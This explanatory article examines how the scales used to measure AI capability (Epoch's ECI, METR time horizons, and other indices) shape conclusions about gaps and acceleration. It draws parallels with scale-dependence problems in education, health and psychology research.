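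Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have steeper slopes, by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The fit corrects for this. On a benchmark with a slope of 1.5, it counts a rise from 50% to 73% as 0.67 units instead of 1. But the correction is accurate only if the slope estimate is, and the factor rose to about 2 when Lewis switched off the regularisation. If the true slope is 2, the rise should count as 0.5 units, and an index that uses 1.5 overstates it by a third. The current Bayesian version also pulls the slopes towards each other, by an amount estimated from the data.

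A benchmark's slope reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty, so newer benchmarks could be steeper because their writers chose tasks of more uniform difficulty. In that case, the fit handles them correctly. Lewis suspects instead that newer benchmarks mostly test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which recent models are especially good at. That would raise both the estimated slopes of these benchmarks and the estimated capabilities of recent models, and it might explain some of the acceleration in ECI around 2024.

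*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes two checks on the choice of benchmarks. In the first, the researchers dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, and 95% of the estimates for the yearly gain of the best models fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units. In the second, they compared benchmarks that leading developers report with those they don't, to see whether developers were training for particular tests. Capability estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, though chance could easily explain the difference. Both results suggest that no small group of benchmarks determines the scale. But dropping benchmarks at random can't reveal a fault that most of the new ones share, which is what Lewis alleges.

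### Two scales that agree on the order

To build an index of AI prices at constant quality, Zhu compared models' prices with their estimated capabilities in each month from January 2025 to July 2026. Newer models were more capable but cost about the same, so the price of a given level of capability fell. The size of that fall depends on how much each gain in capability is worth, and so on the distances between scores on the capability scale.

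Zhu's scale uses the same kind of equation as ECI, with ten benchmarks linking older models to newer ones. Nine had enough data to test whether they worked the same way for models from different years, and six of those failed. One possible reason is that some models had seen the questions during training. Zhu then refitted the scale without those six and recalculated the annual fall in prices, using three ways of handling error in the capability estimates.

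| Capability estimates | All ten linking benchmarks | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random from each model's plausible range | 40% | 29% |
| Moved towards the average if imprecise | 53% | 30% |
| Taken as exact | 59% | 32% |

The two versions of the scale rank models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But the estimated price fall in the last two rows is nearly halved on the second version, while the change in the first row is within the margin of error. If capability estimates are treated as exact, the models on sale improved by about 1.5 standard deviations over the period on both versions. However, a model one standard deviation more capable typically cost 2.7 times as much on the first version and only 1.6 times as much on the second, so the same improvement was worth less on the second. Zhu concludes that "agreement on rankings therefore does not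 license claims about levels or increments."

This is the clearest evidence that two capability scales can rank models in the same order but differ materially in the gaps between them. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with ECI across 504 models, which supports the order in both but doesn't show that either has the right intervals. The order is less reliable for particular kinds of task. When Zhu compared the scale with abilities estimated from individual questions on five benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73, and for chess puzzles it was only 0.10.

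Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, built a scale from results on individual tasks rather than treating each benchmark as one question. They fitted a Rasch model to successes and failures in 923,158 records from 30 benchmarks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software and other tools. They then compared the resulting ranking of models with ECI's. The rank correlation was 0.84 for general capability, across 74 models, and about the same for programming and for mathematics.

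The comparison uses ranks because the two collections contain different benchmarks, so it supports only the order. A second version of the model, which lets each task have its own slope, had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the first. Given Zhu's result, that agreement offers little reassurance about the distances. Messier could still be useful for studying the distances, because the cancellation checks from measurement theory require data on which models succeeded at which tasks, and Epoch AI's index has only one score per benchmark.

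Scores in the collection can also depend heavily on the marking rule. In TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, some tasks have several checks. Krsteski and colleagues report an average score of 15% when an agent has to pass every check and 34% when it gets partial credit. On a set of legal tasks, the two figures are 0.2% and 29%. The marking rule hardly changes the order of the agents on either benchmark, although only five agents were tested on the legal tasks. The legal benchmark would look far beyond today's agents in an index that used the strict scores, but only moderately hard in one that used partial credit.

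### More than one kind of ability

All these scales give each model a single number. This works fairly well for comparing language models, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found some consistent exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its estimated capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models tended to score above their predictions and several Claude models scored below theirs. The gap between a Claude model and a Gemini model therefore depends on how many coding and image benchmarks the index contains.

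Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. The separate indices take the difficulty and slope of their benchmarks from a joint fit, mostly the one behind the general index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that this prevents them from showing long-term trends within a field.

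Even when the single number predicts scores well, what it represents isn't obvious. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor behind them seemed to be a proxy for model size. A statistical model that separated size from abilities was better at predicting scores on tests left out of the fit. If that holds for ECI, part of a gap between two models may reflect a difference in size that matters more for some abilities than for others.

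A single scale works much worse when it includes people as well as AI models. Humans find the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI easy, but most people do badly on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, so a single number for each test-taker can't reproduce both results.

In August 2026, researchers published a version of the index with four abilities instead of one, fitted to humans and AI models together. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the weighted sum of a test-taker's abilities replaces the single capability in the equation. A strong ability can therefore make up for a weak one. The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks), and legacy question answering.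 This version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a version with one ability.

By the researchers' estimates, the best models were ahead of every group of humans on the science axis, including committees of experts, while human experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles. So the gap between humans and AI models differs from one axis to another in direction as well as in size. A single index has to average these differences away or leave some benchmarks out. When the researchers fitted humans on one axis for comparison, they dropped eight benchmarks that humans find easy. (The lead in science may say more about breadth of knowledge than about research. On GPQA Diamond, the best model scored 95% and experts 81%, but skilled people without specialist training scored 22%, slightly less than the 25% expected from guessing.)

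The four axes still lack equal units, because their weighted sum passes through a logistic curve. Using four axes also leaves the researchers with more decisions to make. They had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and at first, repeated runs of the same program produced different sets of axes. The runs produced consistent axes only after the researchers required experts to be at least as good as non-experts at everything and built in an expectation that each new release in a model family would improve on the one before.

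Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, most of all on the agentic axis. In six runs, the best models had just reached the level of a skilled generalist at long practical tasks, while in the other four they were close to overtaking every human group, including committees of experts. The two solutions fit the scores equally well.

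## What happened in other fields when researchers changed the scale?

In education, health and psychology, researchers have recalculated published comparisons on other scales to check which conclusions hold. A difference at a single date usually keeps its direction, but not its size. A change in a difference often disappears or reverses. For example, the gap between two groups of pupils may widen with age on one scale but stay constant or narrow on another.

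### A gap in reading

In the 2000s the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt reported that black children in the United States start school only modestly behind white children in reading, then fall much further behind by third grade, around age nine. If that is right, researchers should look for causes mainly in the school years. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, checked whether the widening depended on the test's scale.

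Bond and Lang's main data were reading scores for 11,414 children in the ECLS-K, a national survey that followed children who entered kindergarten in 1998–99. They replaced each score with T(score), where T is a sixth-degree polynomial, a curve flexible enough to stretch some parts of the range and squeeze others. They searched by computer for the T that made the gap grow most and the T that made it grow least, rejecting any curve that changed the order of the scores. They ran a similar search on a second survey, the CNLSY, which used a different reading test. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations.

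| | Published scale | Least growth | Most growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLS-K, start of kindergarten | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| ECLS-K, end of third grade | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| CNLSY, kindergarten | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| CNLSY, third grade | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.63 |

Depending on the scale, the gap in the ECLS-K grew by anywhere from 0.05 to 0.64, and the gap in the CNLSY either grew by 0.58 or shrank by 0.18, to almost zero. White children had the higher average in every cell of the table, so rescaling changed how much the gap grew but not which group was ahead.

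The scale has this much influence because the two sets of scores hardly overlap. About 95% of the ECLS-K children scored lower when they entered kindergarten than any child did at the end of third grade. A change of scale can therefore widen the gaps between kindergarten scores and narrow the gaps between third-grade scores almost independently. The benchmark scores of AI models released several years apart can overlap just as little.

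Some of the extreme scales look odd. In the CNLSY, they have long flat stretches and sudden jumps. Bond and Lang don't think this rules them out, because learning to read may involve a few large steps. The CNLSY test has one such step built in, since children must pass a section on recognising words before they reach the section on comprehension. But Bond and Lang accept that such wide bounds are not very helpful, so they also looked for the scale on which early scores best predict later ones.

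In the ECLS-K, that scale raised the correlation between the kindergarten and third-grade scores from 0.54 to 0.62. The gap then grew by 0.26 instead of 0.35, and all the growth came after first grade. In the CNLSY, Bond and Lang used a vocabulary test from age three to predict the kindergarten reading score, and the gap shrank slightly, from 0.24 to 0.19. This second result is less certain because 18% of the third-graders scored higher than any kindergartner had, and the data used to choose the scale don't cover those scores.

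Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem because kindergarten scores bunch together at the bottom of the ECLS-K test, which limits how large the gap can be in standard deviations. Even if all the lowest scores had belonged to black children and all the highest to white children, the gap would have been only 1.49 standard deviations in kindergarten, compared with 2.23 in third grade. As a share of this maximum, the actual gap rose only from 27% in kindergarten to 33% in third grade.

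### How wrong would the scale have to be?

A search over all rescalings treats a slight bend in the scale and a series of sudden jumps as equally possible. Nielsen (2015), in *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability*, limited how far the true scale could be from the published one. If scores run from 0 to 1, the limit k is the furthest that any score's true value can be from its published value. For each k, Nielsen worked out the scale that distorts a comparison most, and then found the smallest k at which the comparison changes direction.

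Nielsen used test scores of 15- to 17-year-olds from two pairs of US surveys, one from 1979 and 1997 and the other from 1990 and 2002. The study compared black pupils with white pupils, and pupils from high-income homes with pupils from low-income homes. Most gaps at a single date were robust, and no value of k reversed any gap in the 2002 survey. The least robust were the income gaps in the 1979 survey, which reversed at a k of about 0.13.

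Changes in a gap from one survey to the next were more fragile. Nielsen could reverse all of them, and a k below 0.1 was enough for three of the four changes in the income gap. The smallest k was 0.04, or roughly 0.18 standard deviations. Since primary-school pupils typically gain about 0.07 standard deviations a month, a scale error of two or three months of learning could turn a widening gap into a narrowing one. The changes in the black–white gap between 1990 and 2002 were harder to reverse, requiring a k of about 0.29.

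The contrast arises because a group that is ahead at every percentile has a higher average on every scale that keeps the scores in order, but a gap narrows on every such scale only if the leading group gets worse at every percentile while the trailing group gets better. When both groups improve, some rescaling will make the gap widen.

### Ratings and pass marks

Some US school systems rate teachers by their "value added", the progress their pupils make beyond what earlier scores predict. These ratings compare gains by pupils who start at very different levels, so they depend on a point representing the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. On many tests scored with item response theory, average gains shrink as pupils move up through the grades. Ballou cites a 1981 reading test on which average scores rose by 91 points from first to second grade and by 5 from eleventh to twelfth.

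Ballou rescaled mathematics scores from 98,760 pupils in a Southern state so that the median pupil gained the same amount every year. The curve that converts the old scale to the new one is nearly straight. On the old scale, a pupil who stayed at the 90th percentile from second to third grade gained 0.95 times as much as a pupil who stayed at the 10th. On the new scale, the first pupil gained 7.9 times as much as the second. Teachers with many strong pupils would look far better on the new scale.

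Soland (2017), in *Is teacher value added a matter of scale?*, recalculated teachers' ratings after what he describes as extremely mild changes to the scale. The overall ranking of teachers did not change radically, but a teacher's odds of counting as high- or low-performing could change by a factor of 5. Teachers near a cut-off can move across it even when the ranking as a whole is fairly stable.

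Cut-offs can also distort the gap between groups. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, the percentage of pupils who scored "proficient" became the standard way to report results in the United States. *The problem with “proficiency”* (Ho, 2008) showed that this percentage gives an unrepresentative picture of trends, gaps and trends in gaps, and that the distortion is often dramatic and hard to correct without other data.

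Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves with the same spread and with averages one standard deviation apart. If both groups improve by half a standard deviation, the distance between their averages stays the same. With a low pass mark, one standard deviation below the leading group's original average, the pass rates rise from 84% and 50% to 93% and 69%, so the gap shrinks from 34 points to 24. With a high pass mark, one standard deviation above that average, the pass rates rise from 16% and 2% to 31% and 7%, so the gap grows from 14 points to 24. Two states with identical pupils could therefore report opposite trends because they chose different pass marks. Similarly, when two AI models improve at the same rate, the gap between their scores can shrink on an easy benchmark and grow on a hard one.

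### Survival or death

Inequality can seem to have risen or fallen depending on whether researchers report survival or death. Suppose a country's poorer and richer patients form two groups of equal size, and 60% of the poorer group and 80% of the richer group survive five years after a diagnosis. A new treatment then raises these rates to 80% and 92%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Richer patients' survival rate ÷ poorer patients' | 1.33 | 1.15 |
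| Poorer patients' death rate ÷ richer patients' | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Absolute gap | 20 points | 12 points |
| Logit gap | 0.98 | 1.06 |

Inequality has fallen if we compare survival rates but risen if we compare death rates. If the country withdrew the treatment, both changes would reverse.

Health economists usually summarise inequality across a whole population with the *concentration index*. It ranks people from poorest to richest and gives each a weight, from nearly −1 for the poorest to nearly +1 for the richest. The index is the average of weight times health, divided by average health, so a positive value means richer people are healthier.

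Contoyannis, Hurley and Walli-Attaei (2022), in *When the technical is also normative*, work through a population of five whose life expectancies, from poorest to richest, are 59, 63, 70, 85 and 92 years. The weights are −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, so the weighted average is 7.04. Dividing by the mean of 73.8 years gives an index of 0.095. They then measure ill health instead, as the number of years each person falls short of 120. The weighted average becomes −7.04, but the mean is now 46.2, so the index is −0.152. The index is negative because poorer people have more ill health, but its size is 60% larger for the same five people.

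Counting ill health instead of health can change which of two countries looks more unequal. *On the measurement of relative and absolute income-related health inequality* (Clarke, Gerdtham and colleagues, 2002) compared Sweden and Australia on the eight scales of a standard health questionnaire. Switching from health to ill health reversed the countries' order on two of the eight scales. The order did not reverse on the generalised concentration index, which does not divide by the mean and so measures absolute differences.

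### Is the choice of index a value judgement?

Two economists, Adam Wagstaff and Guido Erreygers, proposed different repairs. Both of their indices have what Erreygers calls the *mirror property*, which means that inequality in health and inequality in ill health have the same size and opposite signs. For an outcome between 0 and 1, with mean μ and weighted average V, the two indices are

Erreygers index = 4V

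Wagstaff index = V/(μ(1 − μ))

With two equal groups, the Erreygers index equals the absolute gap, and the Wagstaff index is close to a quarter of the logit gap, because 1/(μ(1 − μ)) is the slope of the logit at the mean. So these economists were, in effect, arguing over whether to measure in percentage points or in logits. In the new treatment example, the Erreygers index falls from 0.20 to 0.12, while the Wagstaff index rises from 0.238 to 0.249.

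Wagstaff (2009), in *Correcting the concentration index*, objected that using the concentration index commits a researcher to measuring relative inequality, while the Erreygers index inevitably measures absolute inequality. Wagstaff conceded that his own index wasn't purely relative either, but thought this had to be accepted when an outcome has limits. Erreygers (2009), in *Correcting the Concentration Index*, replied that the criticism was unfounded and that Wagstaff's index was no better than his own.

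Later work mostly treats the choice of index as a value judgement. Erreygers and Van Ourti (2010), in *Measuring Socioeconomic Inequality in Health, Health Care and Health Financing*, stress that no index in this family can both be purely relative and have the mirror property. They say that both repaired indices pass the technical tests, so choosing between them takes further value judgements. Kjellsson and Gerdtham (2013), in *On correcting the concentration index for binary variables*, tried to reconcile the two sides by stating the value judgement behind each index, including one that Wagstaff had left undefined.

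One such judgement, which doesn't depend on having more data, is what the most unequal society would look like. Suppose a country has vaccinated only the richest 10% of its people. The Wagstaff index is 1, its maximum, because nobody could distribute that number of vaccinations more unequally. The Erreygers index is only 0.36, because it reaches its maximum only when everyone in the richest half of a country is vaccinated and nobody in the poorer half is.

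Asking the public may not settle it either. Contoyannis and colleagues cite a survey in which a third of respondents thought inequality stays the same when everyone's income rises by the same percentage, and a sixth thought it stays the same when everyone's income rises by the same amount. They know of no such evidence for health. They also reviewed 44 studies that used the concentration index or its variants, of which 38 described only the direction of the inequality and did not explain what its size meant.

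The word "value" fits AI models less well, because fairness isn't an issue when one model is better than another. But the right measure still depends on what someone wants to know.

### Interactions that a rescaling removes

Experimental psychologists often look for interactions, such as a treatment that works better for one group than for another. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) pointed out that psychologists measure something like the percentage of words recalled but draw conclusions about memory, which they can't observe. He argued that these conclusions aren't meaningful unless psychologists specify how the percentage depends on memory.

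Take a memory exercise with invented results:

| | Older adults | Younger adults |
|---|---|---|
| Words recalled without the exercise | 50% | 88% |
| Words recalled with the exercise | 73% | 95% |
| Gain in points | 23 | 7 |
| Gain in logits | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Log error ratio | 0.62 | 0.88 |

The exercise helps older adults more in percentage points, both groups equally in logits, and younger adults more by log error ratio. Researchers call an interaction *removable* if some order-preserving rescaling eliminates it, as the change to logits does here.

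Other interactions are *nonremovable*. If the exercise had raised older adults from 50% to 73% but lowered younger adults from 88% to 70%, it would have helped one group and harmed the other on every scale. An interaction is also nonremovable if one change contains the other. For example, a rise from 50% to 73% contains a rise from 55% to 60%, so it is larger on every scale. The plotted lines cross in both cases, so psychologists also call these crossover interactions. Loftus's argument comes from the same theory as conjoint measurement.

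If two AI models both improve and the leader stays ahead, neither model's range of scores, from old to new, can contain the other's. The interaction can therefore always be removed, because some rescaling that preserves the order of scores makes the two gains equal. A claim that the lead has narrowed between two dates depends on the scale, since another scale with the same order of scores would show it widening.

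More than three decades later, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012) concluded that experimental psychologists were still generally unaware of this argument. They also added a borderline class to Loftus's scheme. If two groups both start at 50% and rise to 60% and 73%, the larger change contains the smaller one, and the interaction survives any rescaling only if the starting points really are equal. If the group that reached 73% actually started at 51%, a rescaling could remove the interaction. A test that fails to find a difference between the starting points doesn't show that they are equal.

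### Searching for bounds

*Test scores' robustness to scaling* (Yi Chang, 2021) presents scale_transformation, a command for the statistics program Stata that lets anyone with individual scores from two dates repeat Bond and Lang's check. The command starts from random polynomials (1,000 by default), adjusts each to make the growth of a gap as large or as small as possible, and discards those that change the order of the scores. It also standardises the scores from both dates together. Bond and Lang had standardised each date separately, which can itself widen or narrow a gap.

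In Yi Chang's example, the gap between boys and girls on a test grew by 0.34 between two years on the original scale and by 0.70 on the most extreme scale the program found. The result is easy to interpret if the gap widens on every scale. Otherwise, the bounds may be too wide to be useful, and the scales that produce them may be very unlikely. Yi Chang suggests discarding scales that produce score distributions unlike those of real tests. The search can also miss the true extremes, because it considers only one family of curves and may stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

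For two pairs of scores, a break-even calculation is simpler. In the example of the new treatment, the survival gap went from 20 points (60% to 80%) to 12 points (80% to 92%). The gap narrowed unless a point in the upper range is worth, on average, at least 1.67 times (20/12) as much as a point in the lower range. In logits, the ratio is 1.8, so the gap grows slightly. The calculation doesn't determine which ratio is right, but it replaces a vague worry about scales with the specific question of how much more the upper points are worth.

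### Using only the order

Another remedy is to ignore the distances between scores and use only their order. One popular measure is the probability that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other. *Somers' d* subtracts the probability of the opposite result, so it runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that neither group tends to be ahead. Transforming the scores doesn't change it as long as their order stays the same.

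Ballou used Somers' d to rate 237 fifth-grade mathematics teachers in one school district. He compared each teacher's pupils with pupils elsewhere who had been in the same tenth of the score range a year earlier. He then rated the same teachers with a conventional regression on the scores. The two methods agreed on 47 of the 59 teachers in the top quarter. If the district paid a bonus to the top quarter, 24 teachers would receive it under one method and not under the other. Three teachers were in the top quarter by one method and the bottom quarter by the other. (The scale isn't responsible for all of this disagreement, because the methods also respond differently to noise and to a few very large gains.)

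Measures that use only the order of scores don't show how far behind someone is. Bond and Lang illustrate this with a test of three skills that pupils learn in sequence. Two black pupils have mastered 0 and 2 skills, and two white pupils have mastered 1 and 2. Of the four possible pairs, the white pupil is ahead in two and behind in one, with one tie, so Somers' d is 0.25 in favour of the white pupils. If every pupil learns one more skill over the next year, d is still 0.25. But d is also 0.25 if the pupil with no skills learns nothing while the other three each learn one more, even though that pupil is now further behind.

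Nielsen gives another reason not to abandon distances completely, since methods that use them need less data to detect a real difference when the scale is nearly right. Nielsen also reports that standard methods, which use distances, show the gap between rich and poor American pupils widening or changing ambiguously in recent decades, while methods that use only the order of scores indicate that it narrowed.

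With one score per AI model, an order-only measure shows only which model is ahead. It can show more when there are many comparisons, such as repeated attempts at the same tasks or votes between pairs of answers.

### Anchoring scores to outcomes

Economists such as Flavio Cunha and James Heckman have instead expressed test scores in units from outside the test, for example by estimating how much children with a given score go on to earn as adults. A ten-point gain then counts for more on the parts of the scale where it goes with a larger rise in earnings.

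Expressing test scores as later earnings replaces one choice of scale with another. Suppose that pupils who score 50, 60 and 70 later earn $20,000, $30,000 and $45,000 a year. In dollars, the step from 60 to 70 is one and a half times the step from 50 to 60. In log earnings, the two steps are equal because each raises earnings by half. Bond and Lang call the choice between wages and log wages "essentially a welfare judgment", because it depends on how much an extra dollar is worth to a poorer person compared with a richer one.

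Ballou also raises practical objections. A scale anchored to earnings may differ from one anchored to years of schooling, and every new test needs its own conversion. The outcomes may not be known for years, so researchers have to use an older test's conversion for the new test in the meantime. Earnings also omit much of what an education is for, and Ballou doubts that anyone could put a price on learning to appreciate great literature.

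## Is AI progress speeding up, and does the answer depend on the scale?

Whether progress appears to be gradually speeding up depends on the scale, because changing the scale can straighten a curve or bend a straight line. A sudden change of pace is harder to attribute to the choice of scale, because no smooth rescaling can create or remove it.

### What rescaling does to a trend

Suppose a developer's best model scores 50% on a test, and each year's new model scores one logit higher than the last. In logits, the trend is a straight line. In percentages, the yearly scores are 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98, which looks like a plateau. In odds, they are 1, 2.7, 7.4, 20 and 55, which looks like exponential growth.

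If y is the score on one scale and z = f(y) is the score on another, the chain rule of calculus gives the pace on the new scale:

dz/dt = f′(y) × dy/dt

Here f′(y) is the slope of f at the current score. If the pace on the old scale suddenly doubles, from 5 points a year to 10, the pace on the new scale also doubles, because the score, and therefore f′(y), is the same just before and just after the change. The pace on the new scale would stay the same only if f had a kink at exactly that score and were half as steep above it as below it.

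This holds only at the moment of the change. Averages over longer periods still depend on the scale. For example, an index might stand at 120 two years before the change, 130 at the change and 150 two years after it.

| Scale | Average yearly gain before | Average yearly gain after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| e^((y − 130)/10) | 0.32 | 3.19 | 10 |
| −e^(−(y − 130)/10) | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.5 |

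On all three scales, the pace of progress doubles on the day of the change. But from the two years before the change to the two years after, the average pace increases tenfold on one scale and halves on another.

Real records also include only a few leading models a year, so they rarely show whether the pace changed in a day or over many months. A smooth scale that bends sharply within a few points could produce a record that looks much like one with a kink.

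### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

A few years ago, researchers argued about whether progress comes suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed close to zero as models grew and then rose sharply. This suggested that nobody could predict such abilities by studying smaller models.

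Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that all-or-nothing scoring often produces the jump. If each task takes 30 independent steps and a model gets credit only when every step is right, a model that gets 90% of steps right completes 4% of the tasks, a model at 95% completes 21%, and a model at 99% completes 74%. A nine-point difference in accuracy per step therefore becomes a 70-point difference on the test. Over 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of tasks appeared under two strict scoring rules. When they gave partial credit in arithmetic, the curves became smooth.

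Raising per-step accuracy to the power of 30 is a smooth rescaling, so it can't create a true jump. It produces a steep bend, which looks like a jump because any real test records very low success rates as zero. For example, a model that gets half the steps right completes only about one 30-step task in a billion.

The reply didn't settle everything. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to someone who needs the correct answer, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) also found that on some tasks, even with partial-credit scoring, models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

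Other studies have found sudden changes within a single training run, where no marking rule is involved. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked a million pieces of text through five training runs and found that the error on individual words or word fragments often rose or fell suddenly. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) examines small models learning algorithmic tasks. Their performance stays level for a long time and then improves abruptly, but they have often already found part of the solution during the plateau.

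Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that sudden breakthroughs happen throughout training and that averaging hides them. So particular skills may well arrive suddenly while the average over thousands of them rises smoothly. The recent dispute about acceleration concerns such averages.

### How METR measures time horizons

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR estimated time horizons from the 228 software tasks that it used until May 2026. Software engineers attempted each task against the clock, and METR took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure. AI models then attempted the same tasks, several times each. METR fitted this curve to each model's results:

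P = σ(α(log h − log t))

P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and α is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With natural logarithms and an α of 1, the odds of success are h/t. A model with a four-hour horizon has odds of 4 on a one-hour task (an 80% chance) and odds of 1/4 on a 16-hour task (a 20% chance).

The ECI uses the same kind of curve, but it estimates difficulty from AI scores, while METR uses the time a task takes humans. This lets METR report its results in units of time, which everyone understands, but it also requires assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount.

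Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by estimating from the data how difficulty depends on the time a task takes humans. Difficulty rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of that time over most of the range, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

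*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) points out that the logistic curve is a matter of convenience, and also tries a curve on which the chance of success halves with each fixed increase in human time. On the paper's mathematical programming problems, the two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. They differ more on tasks much longer than the horizon. For a task ten times as long, the halving curve gives a 0.1% chance of success and the logistic curve, with an α of 1, gives 9%.

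### Hours or doublings?

Lewis found that the logarithm of the time horizon is nearly a straight-line function of the raw score, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a raw score about six percentage points higher, so the same results look roughly linear when plotted as raw scores and exponential when plotted in hours. This close relationship is expected because nearly all the models attempt all the tasks, and the total number of successes then contains most of the information about ability.

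Lewis thinks it is odd to treat hours as units of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had one of 719 minutes. If every extra minute represents the same gain in capability, this 426-minute step was larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the step was 1.3, compared with 6.4 from GPT-4 (about 3.5 minutes) to Opus 4.5.

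He admits that this comparison may be unfair, since the estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. On the time horizon for 80% success, the step was only 40% as large as all earlier progress combined. But other pairs of models, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, give similar results.

Lewis suggests that the exponential may come from people rather than AI. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A child still learning multiplication might need weeks with a textbook to answer a question that a doctoral student answers in an hour, but few people would say that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. The length of a task also depends on who does it. On tasks from METR's own codebase, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired to provide the human baseline times.

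If all the human times were twice as long, all the horizons would double, but their ratios and the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would change only if the hired engineers were unusually slow on long tasks in particular.

There is still a good case for taking hours at face value. Time has a true zero and equal units, and employers pay for labour by the hour. Lewis grants that "can do tasks twice as long" is a reasonable candidate for "twice as productive". Whether it's a good one depends on how a firm's working hours are spread across tasks of different lengths. Suppose, to simplify, that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. If the firm divides its hours equally among tasks of one to two hours, two to four hours, four to eight hours and so on, each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount of work the model can do, and doublings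 are the right unit. If the firm divides its hours equally among two-hour tasks, three-hour tasks, four-hour tasks and so on, each extra hour of horizon adds the same amount, and hours are the right unit.

Workplace evidence fits rather badly with measuring AI progress in hours. Horizons rose from about one hour to about five during 2025 and early 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers estimate, with many caveats, that AI made them anywhere from 20% slower to 20% faster. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark horizons with horizons based on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizons and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not change the growth rate, but Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between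 June and October 2026 than METR's trend, if extended, would predict.

### METR's current estimates

METR's latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that their time horizon, the length of task they can finish, doubles every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold under METR's first estimate of a doubling every seven months.

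The new results also include tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a week therefore applies to software and similar work that a program can check.

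Long tasks are also the hardest to measure. In the suite from January 2026, 31 tasks took people eight hours or more, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that human times had been measured for only five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 13 months of progress at the current rate.

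The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, its time-horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, so part of the faster growth probably came from the change in tasks.

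### The acceleration of 2024

METR's original report suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported this. Later data strengthened the case. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 on the ECI, where growth became 90% faster, and to October 2024 for time horizons, where it became 40% faster. Around then, developers were starting to release *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and were making more use of *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers.

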